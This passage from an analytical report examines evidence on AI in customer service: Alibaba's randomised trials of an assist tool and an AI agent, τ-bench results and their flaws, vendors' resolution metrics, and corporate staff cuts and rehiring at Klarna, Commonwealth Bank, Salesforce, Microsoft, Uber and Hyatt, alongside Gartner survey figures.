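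The size of this split is suspect. The average worker received only about 37 ratings in the four weeks before the trial, so some workers landed in the bottom fifth through bad luck and would have improved anyway, while others reached the top fifth through good luck and would have slipped. Comparing each fifth only with untreated workers from the same fifth would remove this problem, but the regression tables list a single set of day-by-day adjustments for all five groups, which may leave some of it in. The estimated effects of using the tool, taken literally, also imply that a bottom-fifth worker who used it in every chat would go from a rating of 2.2 to 4.3, higher than the top fifth's 4.0 before the trial. That seems too large an effect for a tool that saves a few seconds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their data for this kind of luck and found no strong sign of it, and the top workers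 in their study also lost a little quality. The direction of the Alibaba result is therefore plausible, even if the estimates are too large.

### Why the gains differ so much

The 15% figure is the increase in problems solved per hour, while the 1.1% figure is the reduction in chat length. The American software firm's tool shortened chats by 8.5%, about eight times as much. The two chat-length figures are comparable because both measure the effect of giving workers access to a tool they could ignore.

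Low take-up only partly explains why the gain was smaller at Alibaba than at the American software firm, because even full use would have saved just 4.1%. The trial's short length does not explain much either, since the software firm's workers improved in the first month. Experience should have made Alibaba's gain larger, because everyone in its trial was fairly new and newer workers gained most at the software firm.

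The software firm's workers spent most of a 40-minute chat trying to find out what was wrong, and a tool trained on expert diagnosis could shorten that. On Taobao, diagnosis was already quick, but workers often then had to wait for the customer to reply, contact the seller or get a refund approved. Alibaba already had set procedures and a searchable library of replies, so there was probably less unwritten know-how for the tool to spread.

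A third experiment measured how quickly workers answered each message. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (2026), by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School, covers 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations. Workers answered 22% faster with AI-suggested replies, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. The researchers estimated that a brand-new worker would answer about 70% faster, and that the tool was worth nearly five months of experience. The company gave workers the tool at different times between January and November 2021. The *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* show that tenure, speed and workload did not predict who got it early.

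Workers with the tool replied 22% faster but also sent more messages, so some of the time saved went into longer exchanges. Customers' mood improved overall, but hardly at all when they were complaining again about a problem that no reply could fix, such as repeated delivery failures. Customers who had first dealt with a chatbot that failed to help them suspected they were still talking to a machine when a person answered very quickly. Slower replies improved their mood, so in those chats the company would do better to give up some of the time saving.

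Zhang and Narayandas's field study at a meal delivery company, *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, found that an assist tool improved the mood of workers who only handled chats but worsened the mood of those who also worked on other channels.

### From output per hour to hours of work

Suppose workers solve 15% more problems per hour and the number of problems stays the same. The hours needed equal the number of problems divided by the number solved per hour, so they fall to 1 ÷ 1.15 = 87% of what they were, a 13% cut. By the same calculation, a 50% gain cuts hours by a third, and doubling the number solved per hour cuts them by half.

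Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the saving at 12%. That figure may be left over from the first version of their paper, where they reported a gain of nearly 14%, since 1 − 1/1.14 is about 12%.

In the boot shop, a 13% saving would cut the 200 weekly hours spent on contacts to 174, freeing 2.6 hours for each of the ten workers. Payroll would shrink by less than 13%, because the study measured output only during chat duty, and training and meetings take as long as before. If chat duty fills four-fifths of paid time, payroll would shrink by about 10%.

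At Alibaba, the same reasoning gives a cut of about 1% of jobs. A centre staffed only by workers with more than a year's experience might need just as many staff even with the American firm's tool, because such workers solved no more problems per hour with it. Applying the 15% to every support worker in the world therefore assumes that they all resemble that firm's staff.

None of the three studies observed a cut in hours or jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, total demand for labour or the kind of people the firm hired, and they note that better service might lead customers to ask for more help. In the Alibaba trial, workers with the tool did not handle detectably more chats. They averaged about 19 a day, so a 1.1% gain would have been only a fifth of a chat, too little for the trial to detect. Among the bottom fifth of workers, whose chats shortened most, those with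 the tool handled about 0.7 fewer chats a day than those without it. Workers can take only the chats that the system sends them, so unless the firm puts fewer people on shift, a shorter chat may mean a longer wait for the next one.

A randomised trial among existing workers could not have shown a fall in hiring, because both groups already had jobs with the same employer. If Alibaba had seen good results and decided to hire a thousand fewer people, the decision would have affected both groups equally and the difference between them would have been zero. Measuring the effect on hiring would mean giving the tool to some firms or centres and not others, then counting staff for a year or more. Alibaba gave the tool to everyone the day after its trial ended, and every worker had it by the end of Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, so neither study had a comparison group left.

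### What do the novices' gains mean?

One possible reading of the larger gains for newer workers is that AI helps weaker workers keep their jobs. With AI, someone who would have missed her targets, dealt with many angry customers and quit within months performs like a colleague with six months' experience. The attrition figures are consistent with this reading. The economist David Autor, whom Ni and colleagues cite, has argued more generally that AI could spread expertise and widen what middle-skilled workers can do.

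The same results can be read more pessimistically. Employers pay for experience, either through higher wages or by supporting new staff for months while they learn. If two months on the job with the tool are worth more than six without it, experience is worth less to employers, who may also need fewer new staff.

These two worries affect different people. When experience becomes less valuable, veterans lose out because a firm can more easily replace them with new workers, but newcomers become more worth hiring. Entry-level hiring falls for another reason. The firm needs fewer hours of work, and the easiest way to cut hours is to leave vacancies unfilled.

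Lower attrition also reduces hiring. If a centre has 1,000 workers and 30% leave each year, it hires 300 replacements. If the tool makes the job more bearable and only 20% leave, the centre hires 200, without cutting any jobs. If staffing also falls by 13%, to 870, the centre hires only 70 people that year and about 174 a year after that. The workers who stayed are better off than they would have been and nobody has been dismissed, but the centre has far fewer openings than before.

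Both readings can therefore be right about the same firm. The novices in these studies had already been hired, and the tool probably did help them. Applicants might lose out, but none of the data cover them. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the firm has more work for its faster staff, and payroll records of young workers can provide better evidence on that than trials like these.

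Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility that employers will respond to these gains by seeking AI that replaces workers. The chats used to train a tool that advises new workers can also be used to train software that answers customers directly, and the best workers supply the most useful examples. By August 2024, six months after its trial of the assist tool, Alibaba was testing an AI agent that dealt with Taobao customers itself.

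## What happens when AI handles the conversation itself?

Alibaba tested its AI agent much as it had tested its assist tool, by giving it to a random group of Taobao support workers. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 workers supervised the AI agent and 345 answered every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works for Alibaba, analysed the 680,676 chats these workers received during the trial and the two weeks before it.

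### How the workers and the AI agent shared the chats

Software labelled each incoming chat by whether the AI agent could handle it, and only 39,432 chats (5.8%) qualified. More than half of these were about payments, although payments made up only about 7% of all chats. After-sales problems, which probably include late refunds, made up nearly half of all chats, and almost all of them went to human agents.

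The AI agent identified the problem from the customer's order and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and applied the standard procedure. The supervising worker could watch the chat on a separate screen while answering other customers, and had to finish the chat if it was escalated. Two programs monitored the chat, one for annoyance in the customer's messages and the other for requests that had moved outside the standard procedures.

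In an example from Wang and colleagues, a customer had paid 653 for a product and received only 598 back. The AI agent correctly found that the refund had gone through, but it missed the customer's problem and replied that there was no issue. The worker who took over noticed that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest of the money.

Alibaba's support workers are remote gig workers who earn a fixed amount per chat, adjusted for quality. For chats that the AI agent could take, Alibaba paid workers per chat whether the agent or the worker resolved it. The trial could therefore show whether the AI agent saved time, but Alibaba saved no wages on the chats the agent handled.

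### How the AI agent's chats ended

Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the AI agent's chats by how they ended and compared each with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. They matched the chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance.

| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Customer rating (out of 5) |
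|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person stepped in | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |
| Software escalated it because the problem was beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated it because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |

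The changes in duration in the table differ from those in the paper, which gives a 64.6% fall for chats that no person joined. Wang and colleagues estimated changes in the logarithm of duration and reported them as percentages. This makes little difference for small changes, but a change of −0.646 in the logarithm is a fall of 48%.

Alibaba randomised the workers but not how each chat ended, so the table is weaker evidence than the trial as a whole. Easy chats are more likely to end without a person, and they would probably have been short with a person too. A customer who got angry with the AI agent might also have got angry with a person. Matching on how a chat began can't fully correct for this, so the 48% and the 50% are probably too large.

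The fall in ratings for chats where no person stepped in is harder to explain away. These chats had gone smoothly enough that neither the software nor the worker intervened, yet customers rated them almost a full point lower. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, and the AI agent followed the same procedures as the workers, so Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how it communicated. That seems plausible, but the trial did not test it.

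Chats that the software escalated because the customer was frustrated had the worst outcomes. These handovers tended to come late, when the customer was already annoyed. Workers then sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and were less likely to volunteer explanations or follow up. Wang and colleagues think the workers made less effort because they saw little chance of winning these customers back, though they sent only about one message fewer.

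Workers who took over on their own judgement stepped in earlier, and their chats went better. The researchers conclude that early intervention helps, but the workers may also have picked chats they thought they could rescue.

The randomised comparison covers all eligible chats, however they ended. Average ratings fell by 0.412 points. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, although analysing the data by hour instead of by day gave a similar rise that was statistically significant. Weighting the rating changes in the table by their shares gives a fall of about 0.45, close to the randomised result. About two-thirds of that fall comes from chats the AI agent finished alone. Ratings are an imperfect guide, since customers rated only 17% of chats.

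### Most of the time saved was on other chats

According to Wang and colleagues, the average duration of eligible chats fell by 16.8%, or 15.5% after converting the log estimate to a percentage change. Chats that the AI agent could not take also became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2%.

We can estimate how much each kind of chat contributed by multiplying its change by its share of the total. Ineligible chats contributed 94.2% × 1.8 = 1.7 percentage points, and eligible chats contributed 5.8% × 16.8 = 1.0 points. Nearly two-thirds of the combined 2.7 points came from chats that did not involve the AI agent.

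The two contributions do not add up to 3.2 because the three estimates come from separate regressions. Each regression gives every worker's day equal weight, however many chats it contained, and many days had no eligible chats. The split is also uncertain. Allowing for sampling error, the change on ineligible chats could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.2%, so they could contribute between 0.4 and 3 points. The gain on eligible chats is uncertain too, because the four groups in the table imply a cut of only about 9%. On the logarithmic scale of the regressions, the extra time on escalated chats offset more than half of the time that the AI agent saved in the chats it finished alone.

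The ineligible chats probably improved because workers gave them a little more attention. A Taobao worker has about three chats open at once. Workers who supervised the AI agent switched away from each ineligible chat slightly less often, and spent six seconds less on other chats while it was open. The ineligible chats became shorter by a similar amount, eight seconds, and their customers liked the service a little better.

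A shorter chat saves the customer's time but may not save paid worker time, because workers were active for only 248 of the average chat's 462 seconds and spent the rest on other chats or waiting for the customer to reply. The trial did not change how many chats workers had open at once, and Alibaba did not test whether it could manage with fewer workers.

The AI agent finished 35% of the 5.8%, or about 2% of all chats that reached these workers. If those chats took as much work as the average chat, the AI agent could have replaced at most 2% of the workers' active time, before subtracting the time they spent supervising it.

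Wang and colleagues also discuss whether firms should have specialist supervisors for AI agents. Specialists might notice frustrated customers sooner, but they would deal all day with customers the AI had failed to help, and might lose touch with ordinary support work. The gain on other chats also depended on the same people doing both jobs. The experiment tested only this arrangement, so we don't know whether specialists would do better.

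### Tests with simulated customers

The Taobao results are more than two years old, and language models have improved a great deal since. Most of the controlled evidence on newer systems comes from tests in which software simulates the customer. The best known is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), released in June 2024 by Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service.

Each τ-bench task gives a simulated customer a goal, such as returning some of the items in an order. The AI agent must talk to the customer, look up the records, follow the company's policy and make the right changes. Usually it passes only if the final state of the database matches the correct one, and in the original version it also had to give the customer all the required information. The original test had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and Sierra later added technical support for mobile phones. This is much stricter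 than counting chats that end without a human agent stepping in, because an AI that calmed a customer but didn't issue her refund would fail.

The leading models now pass most of these tasks. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated the test into Japanese, adapted names and addresses, and repaired faulty tasks. On this version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of the retail tasks and 99.4% of the telecom tasks. Anthropic has since released a successor, so these scores may be slightly out of date.

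Older scores need more caution because errors in the test raised some and lowered others. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were impossible to solve or had no single correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% of the faulty airline tasks in English and 78% of the repaired Japanese versions. A different error raised the scores of weak models. The scoring program left out attempts in which a model repeatedly returned nothing, so one very small model scored 93.3% on airline tasks. It scored 28.7% once Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures.

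*Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. They can make an AI agent look worse than it is. Yano and colleagues had a language model assign blame for each failure of GLM-5.2, one of the best freely downloadable models. In the Japanese retail tasks, it attributed 36 of the 63 failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. Simulations could also make an agent look better than it is, because real customers can be angrier and vaguer than simulated ones, or may leave.

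Sierra made the test harder in March 2026 with a set of banking tasks. In the earlier tasks, the AI agent receives the company's policy at the start. In the banking tasks, it has to search 698 documents, and some of its tools are mentioned only there. The average task requires information from nearly 19 documents and between nine and ten actions in the bank's systems. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about a quarter of the tasks, and about 40% when given the right documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reported a best score of 37.4% by May. At the start of December, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of two other models. Artificial Analysis is an independent testing firm that runs the test itself, so its scores are not exactly comparable with Sierra's, but the best score has roughly doubled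 in nine months.

Sierra also measures how often a model solves the same task on all four of four tries, which matters to a bank that needs to handle disputed payments correctly every time. The best model in May did so on 20.6% of tasks. If each try had had an independent 37.4% chance of success, the figure would have been only 2% (0.374 to the fourth power). The failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and more than half of the model's successes came from tasks that it solved every time. This is encouraging for automation because a firm can give an AI agent the kinds of problem it reliably solves and send the rest to people, as Alibaba did.

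According to Sierra, some failures came from doing too much. Many models took the right steps and then added others the customer had not asked for, such as opening a fraud dispute as well as requesting a replacement card. A score that gives partial credit would hide some of these errors. Artificial Analysis uses another test of 657 office workflows in six areas, including customer support, and a model scores zero on any task where it breaks a rule. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 68.5% of the objectives on average, but completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full without breaking a rule.

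These scores don't show what share of a real company's contacts the model could handle. Sierra chose the banking tasks to be difficult, whereas real queues contain many simple questions about balances and passwords. Its two reports give no human score, so we can't tell how many of the tasks a trained bank worker would get right. The tests also supply working tools for every step, which many companies don't have. "It's the API, not the AI," said Ashish Nagar, head of the contact-centre software firm Level AI, in UC Today's *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (2026). He meant that connecting an AI agent to a company's old computer systems is often harder than getting it to understand the customer. In the boot shop, the agent would need access to the warehouse and payment systems.

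### Phone calls are harder

An AI agent on the phone has to hear the customer correctly, reply quickly and stop talking at the right time. In March 2026, Sierra tested voice systems on simulated calls with accents, background noise and poor connections. The voice systems completed between 26% and 38% of tasks, while text models that could reason at length before replying completed about 85%. Many calls failed at the start, when the system misheard a name or email address and could not find the customer's account.

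*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of the test to run 4,500 simulated calls in six languages. Ray and several of the co-authors work for Sierra. The best system, from xAI's Grok family, completed 75.1% of tasks on average. The other four, versions of OpenAI's and Google's voice models, completed between 36% and 56%.

Despite its success, Grok averaged nearly 25 minutes per call, compared with 12 to 14 for the others, and interrupted the caller in 89% of its calls. The test does not measure whether a person would have stayed on the line. Ray and colleagues also found large differences between languages. In Korean, text systems completed 82.0% of tasks and voice systems 40.9%, partly because the voice systems put customers' names in the wrong order when looking them up. Progress on chat therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to phone work, or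 from one language to another.

### What firms count as resolved

Firms publish much higher rates for their own AI agents than Alibaba's 35%. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in May 2026 that its chat platform resolved almost nine in ten conversations without a worker, according to UC Today. The software company Intercom reported in *Transformation in action* that 81% of its own customer service was automated. Both figures are self-reported, and neither company compared its results with those of similar customers who reached a person, as Alibaba did. The bank's figure is best read as containment unless we know what it counted as resolving a conversation.

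Intercom, which sells an AI agent called Fin and renamed itself Fin in May 2026, explains how it measures resolutions. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer either confirms that the agent's last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second case an assumed resolution, which would include a customer who gives up and closes the window. The company charges businesses $0.99 for each resolution, so it earns more when it counts more of them.

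Some of Intercom's users have complained about this. In a thread on its forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a staff member corrected an earlier announcement and said that Fin's answer could still count as a resolution even if a support worker replied after it. In another thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a user described workers correcting a wrong answer before the customer could ask for a person, and the system still recorded an assumed resolution. One user reported that customers had explicitly confirmed only 15% of resolutions at first, and almost 30% after a change of settings. These are a few customers' experiences, and we can't tell from them how often this happens. Other vendors use stricter rules. SparrowDesk counts a resolution only after 24 hours with no further messages, still much shorter than the seven days in the Taobao trial.

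Intercom reported that Fin's average rate was 51% at the launch of its second version, in *Meet Fin 2*, and 67% across more than 7,000 customer teams in March 2026. In August, Aissist, a competitor, quoted Intercom's latest claim as 76% across more than 12,000 customers. The rate would have been about 72% by then if it had kept rising at the earlier pace of about one point a month.

Part of the jump may come from a change in how the resolution rate is calculated. In July 2026, Fin stopped counting conversations in which the software was active but had no chance to answer. In the company's example, a business has 1,000 conversations, and Fin is active in 750, gets the chance to answer 500 and resolves 250. The same 250 resolutions give a rate of 33% under the old method (250 out of 750) and 50% under the new one (250 out of 500). Aissist does not give the method behind the 76%.

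There is a reasonable case for using the new method to judge the quality of Fin's answers, because Fin can't resolve a conversation that the business has told it to pass on. But an estimate of how much human work remains needs to include the conversations this method leaves out, such as those where customers ask for a person before asking anything else. Fin also publishes an automation rate, which divides resolved conversations by all conversations and stays at 25% in the example.

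Alibaba's trial shows how much these measures can differ for the same system. The AI agent ended 35% of its chats without a person, which a vendor could report as its containment rate. If about 43% of those customers came back within a week, as customers did across all the chats in the trial, the agent solved about 20% of its cases by the seven-day standard. About two-fifths of the chats that workers appeared to resolve would also fail that standard. The chats that the agent ended without a person made up 2% of all the chats that reached the support team.

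## Which firms replaced support workers with AI, and which took people back?

Neither of Alibaba's trials involved a decision about how many people to employ, but other companies have made such decisions and discussed them publicly. Their accounts are weaker evidence than a trial, because a company that cuts its support team has no unchanged team for comparison, and its managers usually want the results seen in a particular way. These accounts are still the most direct evidence available of substitution inside particular firms. Substitution can affect employees, an outsourcer's workers, or applicants the firm would otherwise have hired, and most reports cover only one of these groups.

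### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is known both for replacing support workers with AI and for regretting it. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time support workers.

Converting the chats into 700 workers looks reasonable. If 700 people shared 2.3 million chats, each would handle about 3,300 in a month, or one every three minutes of working time. Taobao's workers were active for about four minutes per chat, and at that pace the same chats would have taken nearly 1,000 people. But the estimate of 700 is right only if all of those customers would otherwise have reached a worker and few of them came back later with the same problem.

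Klarna paused hiring and let its workforce shrink as people left, so the 700 figure was also not a count of dismissals. Part of the effect fell on people Klarna might otherwise have hired.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in the company's decisions and that quality had suffered. Klarna then started a small pilot of remote support work with flexible hours. An Information Age article about a similar case in Australia, *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error*, described Klarna as having "rehired" some of its support staff. Bussewitz (2026) wrote only that Klarna "began recruiting" again, in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*. "Began recruiting" fits the pilot better, since Klarna was offering a new kind of job.

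Meanwhile the AI agent went on handling most of the chats. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call that the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time workers, up from 700, and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). CXM dates the 700 to the beginning of 2025, but Klarna was already using that figure in February 2024, so the 22% rise may have taken almost two years. The savings claim is hard to believe if it refers to a single year, because it would come to about $70,000 per worker replaced, and full-time work at the American median wage for the job pays about $40,000. Either the $60 million covers a longer period or it includes more than wages.

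Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose from $44 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to its results for that quarter. In the second quarter of 2026 they were $58 million, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier, according to Klarna (2026). Over that year, revenue grew by 27% and the number of active customers by 8%, so Klarna spent about a tenth less on service and operations per dollar of revenue but about 5% more per customer.

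These accounts don't show whether the AI agent saved money. Klarna may have spent less than it would have without the agent, even if its spending didn't fall. The cost item also combines support with other operations, and exchange rates affect the dollar figures because Klarna's largest market is Germany. But "the work of 853 people" doesn't mean that Klarna now spends less on service than it used to.

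Klarna added a few people alongside an AI agent that was taking on more work. This was not a reversal, which would have moved most of the chats back to people. Still, Siemiatkowski's admission came fifteen months after the announcement, which shows how slowly a quality problem can surface. A company's claims about its first month therefore deserve little weight.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

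The Commonwealth Bank did reverse a small cut. In July 2025 Australia's largest bank planned to remove 90 jobs, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*. The union attributed only 45 of them to a voice bot that the bank had put on its enquiries line in June. The others included jobs answering customers' online chats, which the union suspected were being offshored because, it said, the bank's Indian operation was doing the same work and advertising for more staff.

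The bank claimed that the bot was reducing calls, but workers described rising call volumes, managers offering overtime and team leaders answering the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts. The bank told Information Age that its assessment had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payout.

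The bank admitted that it still needed the work done but did not explain why. The bot may have handled fewer calls than the bank expected, or customers may have called more for other reasons. The bank had decided on the cuts within weeks of switching the bot on. The 45 jobs were under 2% of its 2,400 contact-centre staff. Neither the bank nor the union mentioned the other 45 in its statement.

A year later the bank made a much larger cut, which it has not reversed. Hundreds of people who answered the bank's chats lost their jobs, many of them contractors working near Johannesburg for the outsourcer Nutun, according to Capital Brief's *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Current and former Nutun workers said that AI was doing a growing share of their work while the bank scaled back its contract. One person familiar with the operation put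 the saving at tens of millions of dollars a year.

This case offers better evidence of substitution than most of the others. The workers saw chats go to the software, and the bank said its platform resolved almost nine in ten conversations unaided. But the sources are anonymous, nobody has published an exact number of jobs, and the bank's figure may only count chats that never reached a person, whether or not the customer's problem was solved.

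The bank answered that it had hired more than 140 people across its Australian contact centres since the start of 2026, according to People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands*. UC Today described these as 140 added roles over six months, but some of the hires may have replaced people who left. If the bank still has about 2,400 contact-centre staff, 140 hires in half a year would cover departures only if attrition is below about 12% a year. American centres lose 30% of their staff a year. An Australian bank may well keep its staff longer, but the figure doesn't show that its Australian team grew.

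Employment law helps to explain why the two cuts ended differently. The 45 employees had a union that could take their dispute to a tribunal. People Matters points out that contractors generally fall outside the consultation and redundancy duties in Australia's Fair Work Act. In May 2026 the bank announced a A$90 million programme to retrain staff and give them early warning of changes, but it is unclear whether this covers workers at outsourcing firms. Reversing the 45 job cuts gave the bank a reputation for changing its mind about AI, although it later cut several times as many jobs.

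### Salesforce and Microsoft

Salesforce, a business software company, made unusually deep cuts. According to CX Dive, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that its support workforce had fallen from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, a drop of about 44%. Benioff credited AI agents, which Salesforce also sells, with handling millions of conversations.

CX Dive lists Salesforce among companies that laid off support workers, but Benioff's two totals show only how much the department shrank. Some of the 4,000 may have left by choice or moved to other departments. At the American attrition rate of 30% a year, a department of 9,000 that hired nobody would shrink to 5,000 in about 20 months without any dismissals. It could take longer at Salesforce, where staff may leave less often. How the workers left matters less for measuring substitution than it does to them, because 4,000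 fewer people are doing the work in either case.

Microsoft's cut was larger, from about 50,000 support workers to 40,000, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both numbers come from one unnamed person, and the fall happened over "recent years", according to Slashdot's extract from Bloomberg. The numbers include both employees and contractors, so we don't know how many of the 10,000 were Microsoft employees.

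Allwork.Space's *Microsoft Saving More Than $500 Million Using AI While Slashing Jobs* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that AI had saved more than $500 million in Microsoft's call centres over the previous year. By April 2026 Microsoft was claiming savings of about $750 million a year. If all of that came from the 10,000 jobs, each job would have cost $75,000 a year, which seems high for a workforce that includes contractors. Microsoft is probably also counting the cost of workers it would otherwise have hired. Like Salesforce, Microsoft sells the AI tools to which it attributes its savings.

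### Uber and Hyatt

On 22 July 2026 Uber announced that it had cut 10% of the jobs in community operations, its support team. A spokesperson said the cuts were meant to simplify operations, strengthen "in-person collaboration" and continue to "embrace AI". The Star's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026) described it as the first time Uber had tied layoffs to AI efficiency. Uber also asked the team's remote workers to relocate to a hub office. Some will presumably quit instead, so the team will shrink further for reasons unrelated to AI.

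The head of the division, Megha Yethadka, wrote to staff, "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes." Uber seems to have been tidying its operations so that it could automate them later, which is also how CX Today interpreted the message. Uber sends customers to an AI chatbot in its app, so the chatbot had probably taken over some of the work already, but Uber didn't say in the announcement how many of the lost jobs were due to it.

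Six weeks later Uber announced that it would cut 10% of its entire workforce of about 36,600, or more than 3,600 jobs, and this time it didn't cite AI. Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026) quotes a memo in which the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wrote of "removing layers" and "simplifying team structures". Apart from the mention of AI, the company had given much the same reasons in July, although it may plausibly have believed that AI mattered more in support.

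The hotel group Hyatt reduced its guest services and support staff for the Americas by about 30% in June 2025, citing "the evolving nature of guest inquiries and shifting business needs", according to Hotel Dive. A year later, Bloomberg included the cut in an article on AI's "decimation" of call-centre jobs. A Hyatt spokesperson said the decision was unrelated to AI, according to UC Today. But Pat Nestor, who runs Hyatt's AI and data analytics, said reducing support costs was "clearly a driver" of the company's move to automate booking changes and receipt requests.

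Offshoring was another possible explanation from the start. Hotel Management's *Reports: Hyatt lays off 300 Global Care Center phone agents* relayed claims from a Reddit forum that Hyatt had dismissed 300 phone workers in the United States, kept 35, and sent the rest of the work to a call centre in El Salvador. That would be a cut of 90%, not 30%. Both figures could be right if the whole Americas operation had about 1,000 people, most of them outside that phone team. The forum posts are weak evidence, but if they are accurate, workers in El Salvador took over the jobs and AI replaced few or none of the dismissed workers.

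### How common are cuts and rehiring?

We can't infer what a typical employer has done from six well-known companies. Gartner's surveys of people who run support departments are more useful for that because they include companies that never made the news. The table compares two of these surveys. The 2025 figures come from Gartner (2025) and Gartner (2026), and the 2026 figures come from *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026), an interview with two Gartner analysts. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

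| What support leaders reported | Autumn 2025 (321 leaders) | July–August 2026 (275 leaders) |
|---|---|---|
| Had cut support workers because of AI | 20% | 21% |
| Average cut among those organisations | – | 16.7% over 18 months |
| Stable staffing with more customers to serve | 55% | – |
| Reducing staff gradually through attrition | 63% | – |
| Hiring freeze | – | 45% |
| Layoffs or other forced cuts | 31%, including cuts planned up to early 2027 | 20% |
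| Moving workers to other roles within support | 75% | 71% |
| Moving workers to other business units | – | 39% |
| Hiring specialists to support AI | 42% | More than half |
| Had rehired after earlier cuts | – | 7% |
| Planned to rehire within 18 months | – | 11% |

The 21% of organisations that cut staff because of AI cut an average of 16.7%. If the other 79% cut nobody for that reason, the average loss across all the organisations was about 3.5% over 18 months, or a little over 2% a year. This average counts each organisation equally, whatever its size. If large companies such as Salesforce and Microsoft cut more deeply than small ones, the share of all support jobs lost would be higher than 3.5%.

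The share of organisations that had cut staff barely changed between the surveys. The comparison could miss a real rise, because the surveys sampled different leaders and were small enough that each figure could be off by four or five percentage points. But a company that had cut staff by October 2025 would normally still report it the following August. Companies that made their first cuts in between should have added to the share, so a rush of new cuts would probably have been visible.

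The 21% may leave out a good deal of shrinkage, however, because 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze. At 30% annual attrition, a department that hires nobody loses 16.7% of its staff in about six months. Many of the freezes must therefore have been partial or recent, or their leaders did not count unfilled vacancies as cuts caused by AI. The 2025 survey has the same gap, with 63% shrinking through attrition and only 20% reporting a cut because of AI. If every organisation with a freeze in 2026 had shrunk by 16.7% because of AI, the average loss would be 7.5% instead of 3.5%. That is probably too high, since firms also freeze hiring when business is poor, but the estimate depends heavily on what managers count as a cut.

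Gartner reports that 55% of leaders served more customers with the same staff. Where AI handled the extra contacts, it substituted for labour that the firm would otherwise have paid for, even though nobody lost a job. Gartner instead treats the figure as evidence that AI is raising efficiency and not eliminating jobs.

Rehiring may be fairly common among companies that cut staff, but it probably restores few jobs. If all the 7% of companies that had rehired were among the 21% that had cut staff because of AI, a third of the companies that made AI cuts had already rehired. That is an upper limit, because the 7% covers rehiring after earlier cuts of any kind. Kathy Ross, one of the two analysts, told Gibson that these early signs support Gartner's prediction that half of such companies will rehire by 2027.

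If every company in the 7% had made a cut of average size and then restored every job, about 1.2 of the 3.5 percentage points would have come back, leaving a net loss of about 2.3%. The true amount restored is almost certainly smaller, because a company counts towards the 7% if it took back even one worker. In October Gartner (2026) also forecast that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the workers they had replaced with AI.

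Companies seem to be cutting staff before they know what the software can do. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the organisations in the 2026 survey had achieved the return they expected from AI. Since 21% had cut staff because of AI, at least four in five of the companies that cut had not yet seen that return. Those cuts weren't necessarily all mistakes, because a return can be positive and still fall short of expectations. The Commonwealth Bank fits this pattern, as it cut jobs when its voice bot had been running for only a few weeks. Betsy Summers, a Forrester analyst quoted by Bussewitz, thinks that employers also overlook the work people do outside their job descriptions, such as sensing a customer's mood, until those people have gone.

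### Why announcements and reversals mislead

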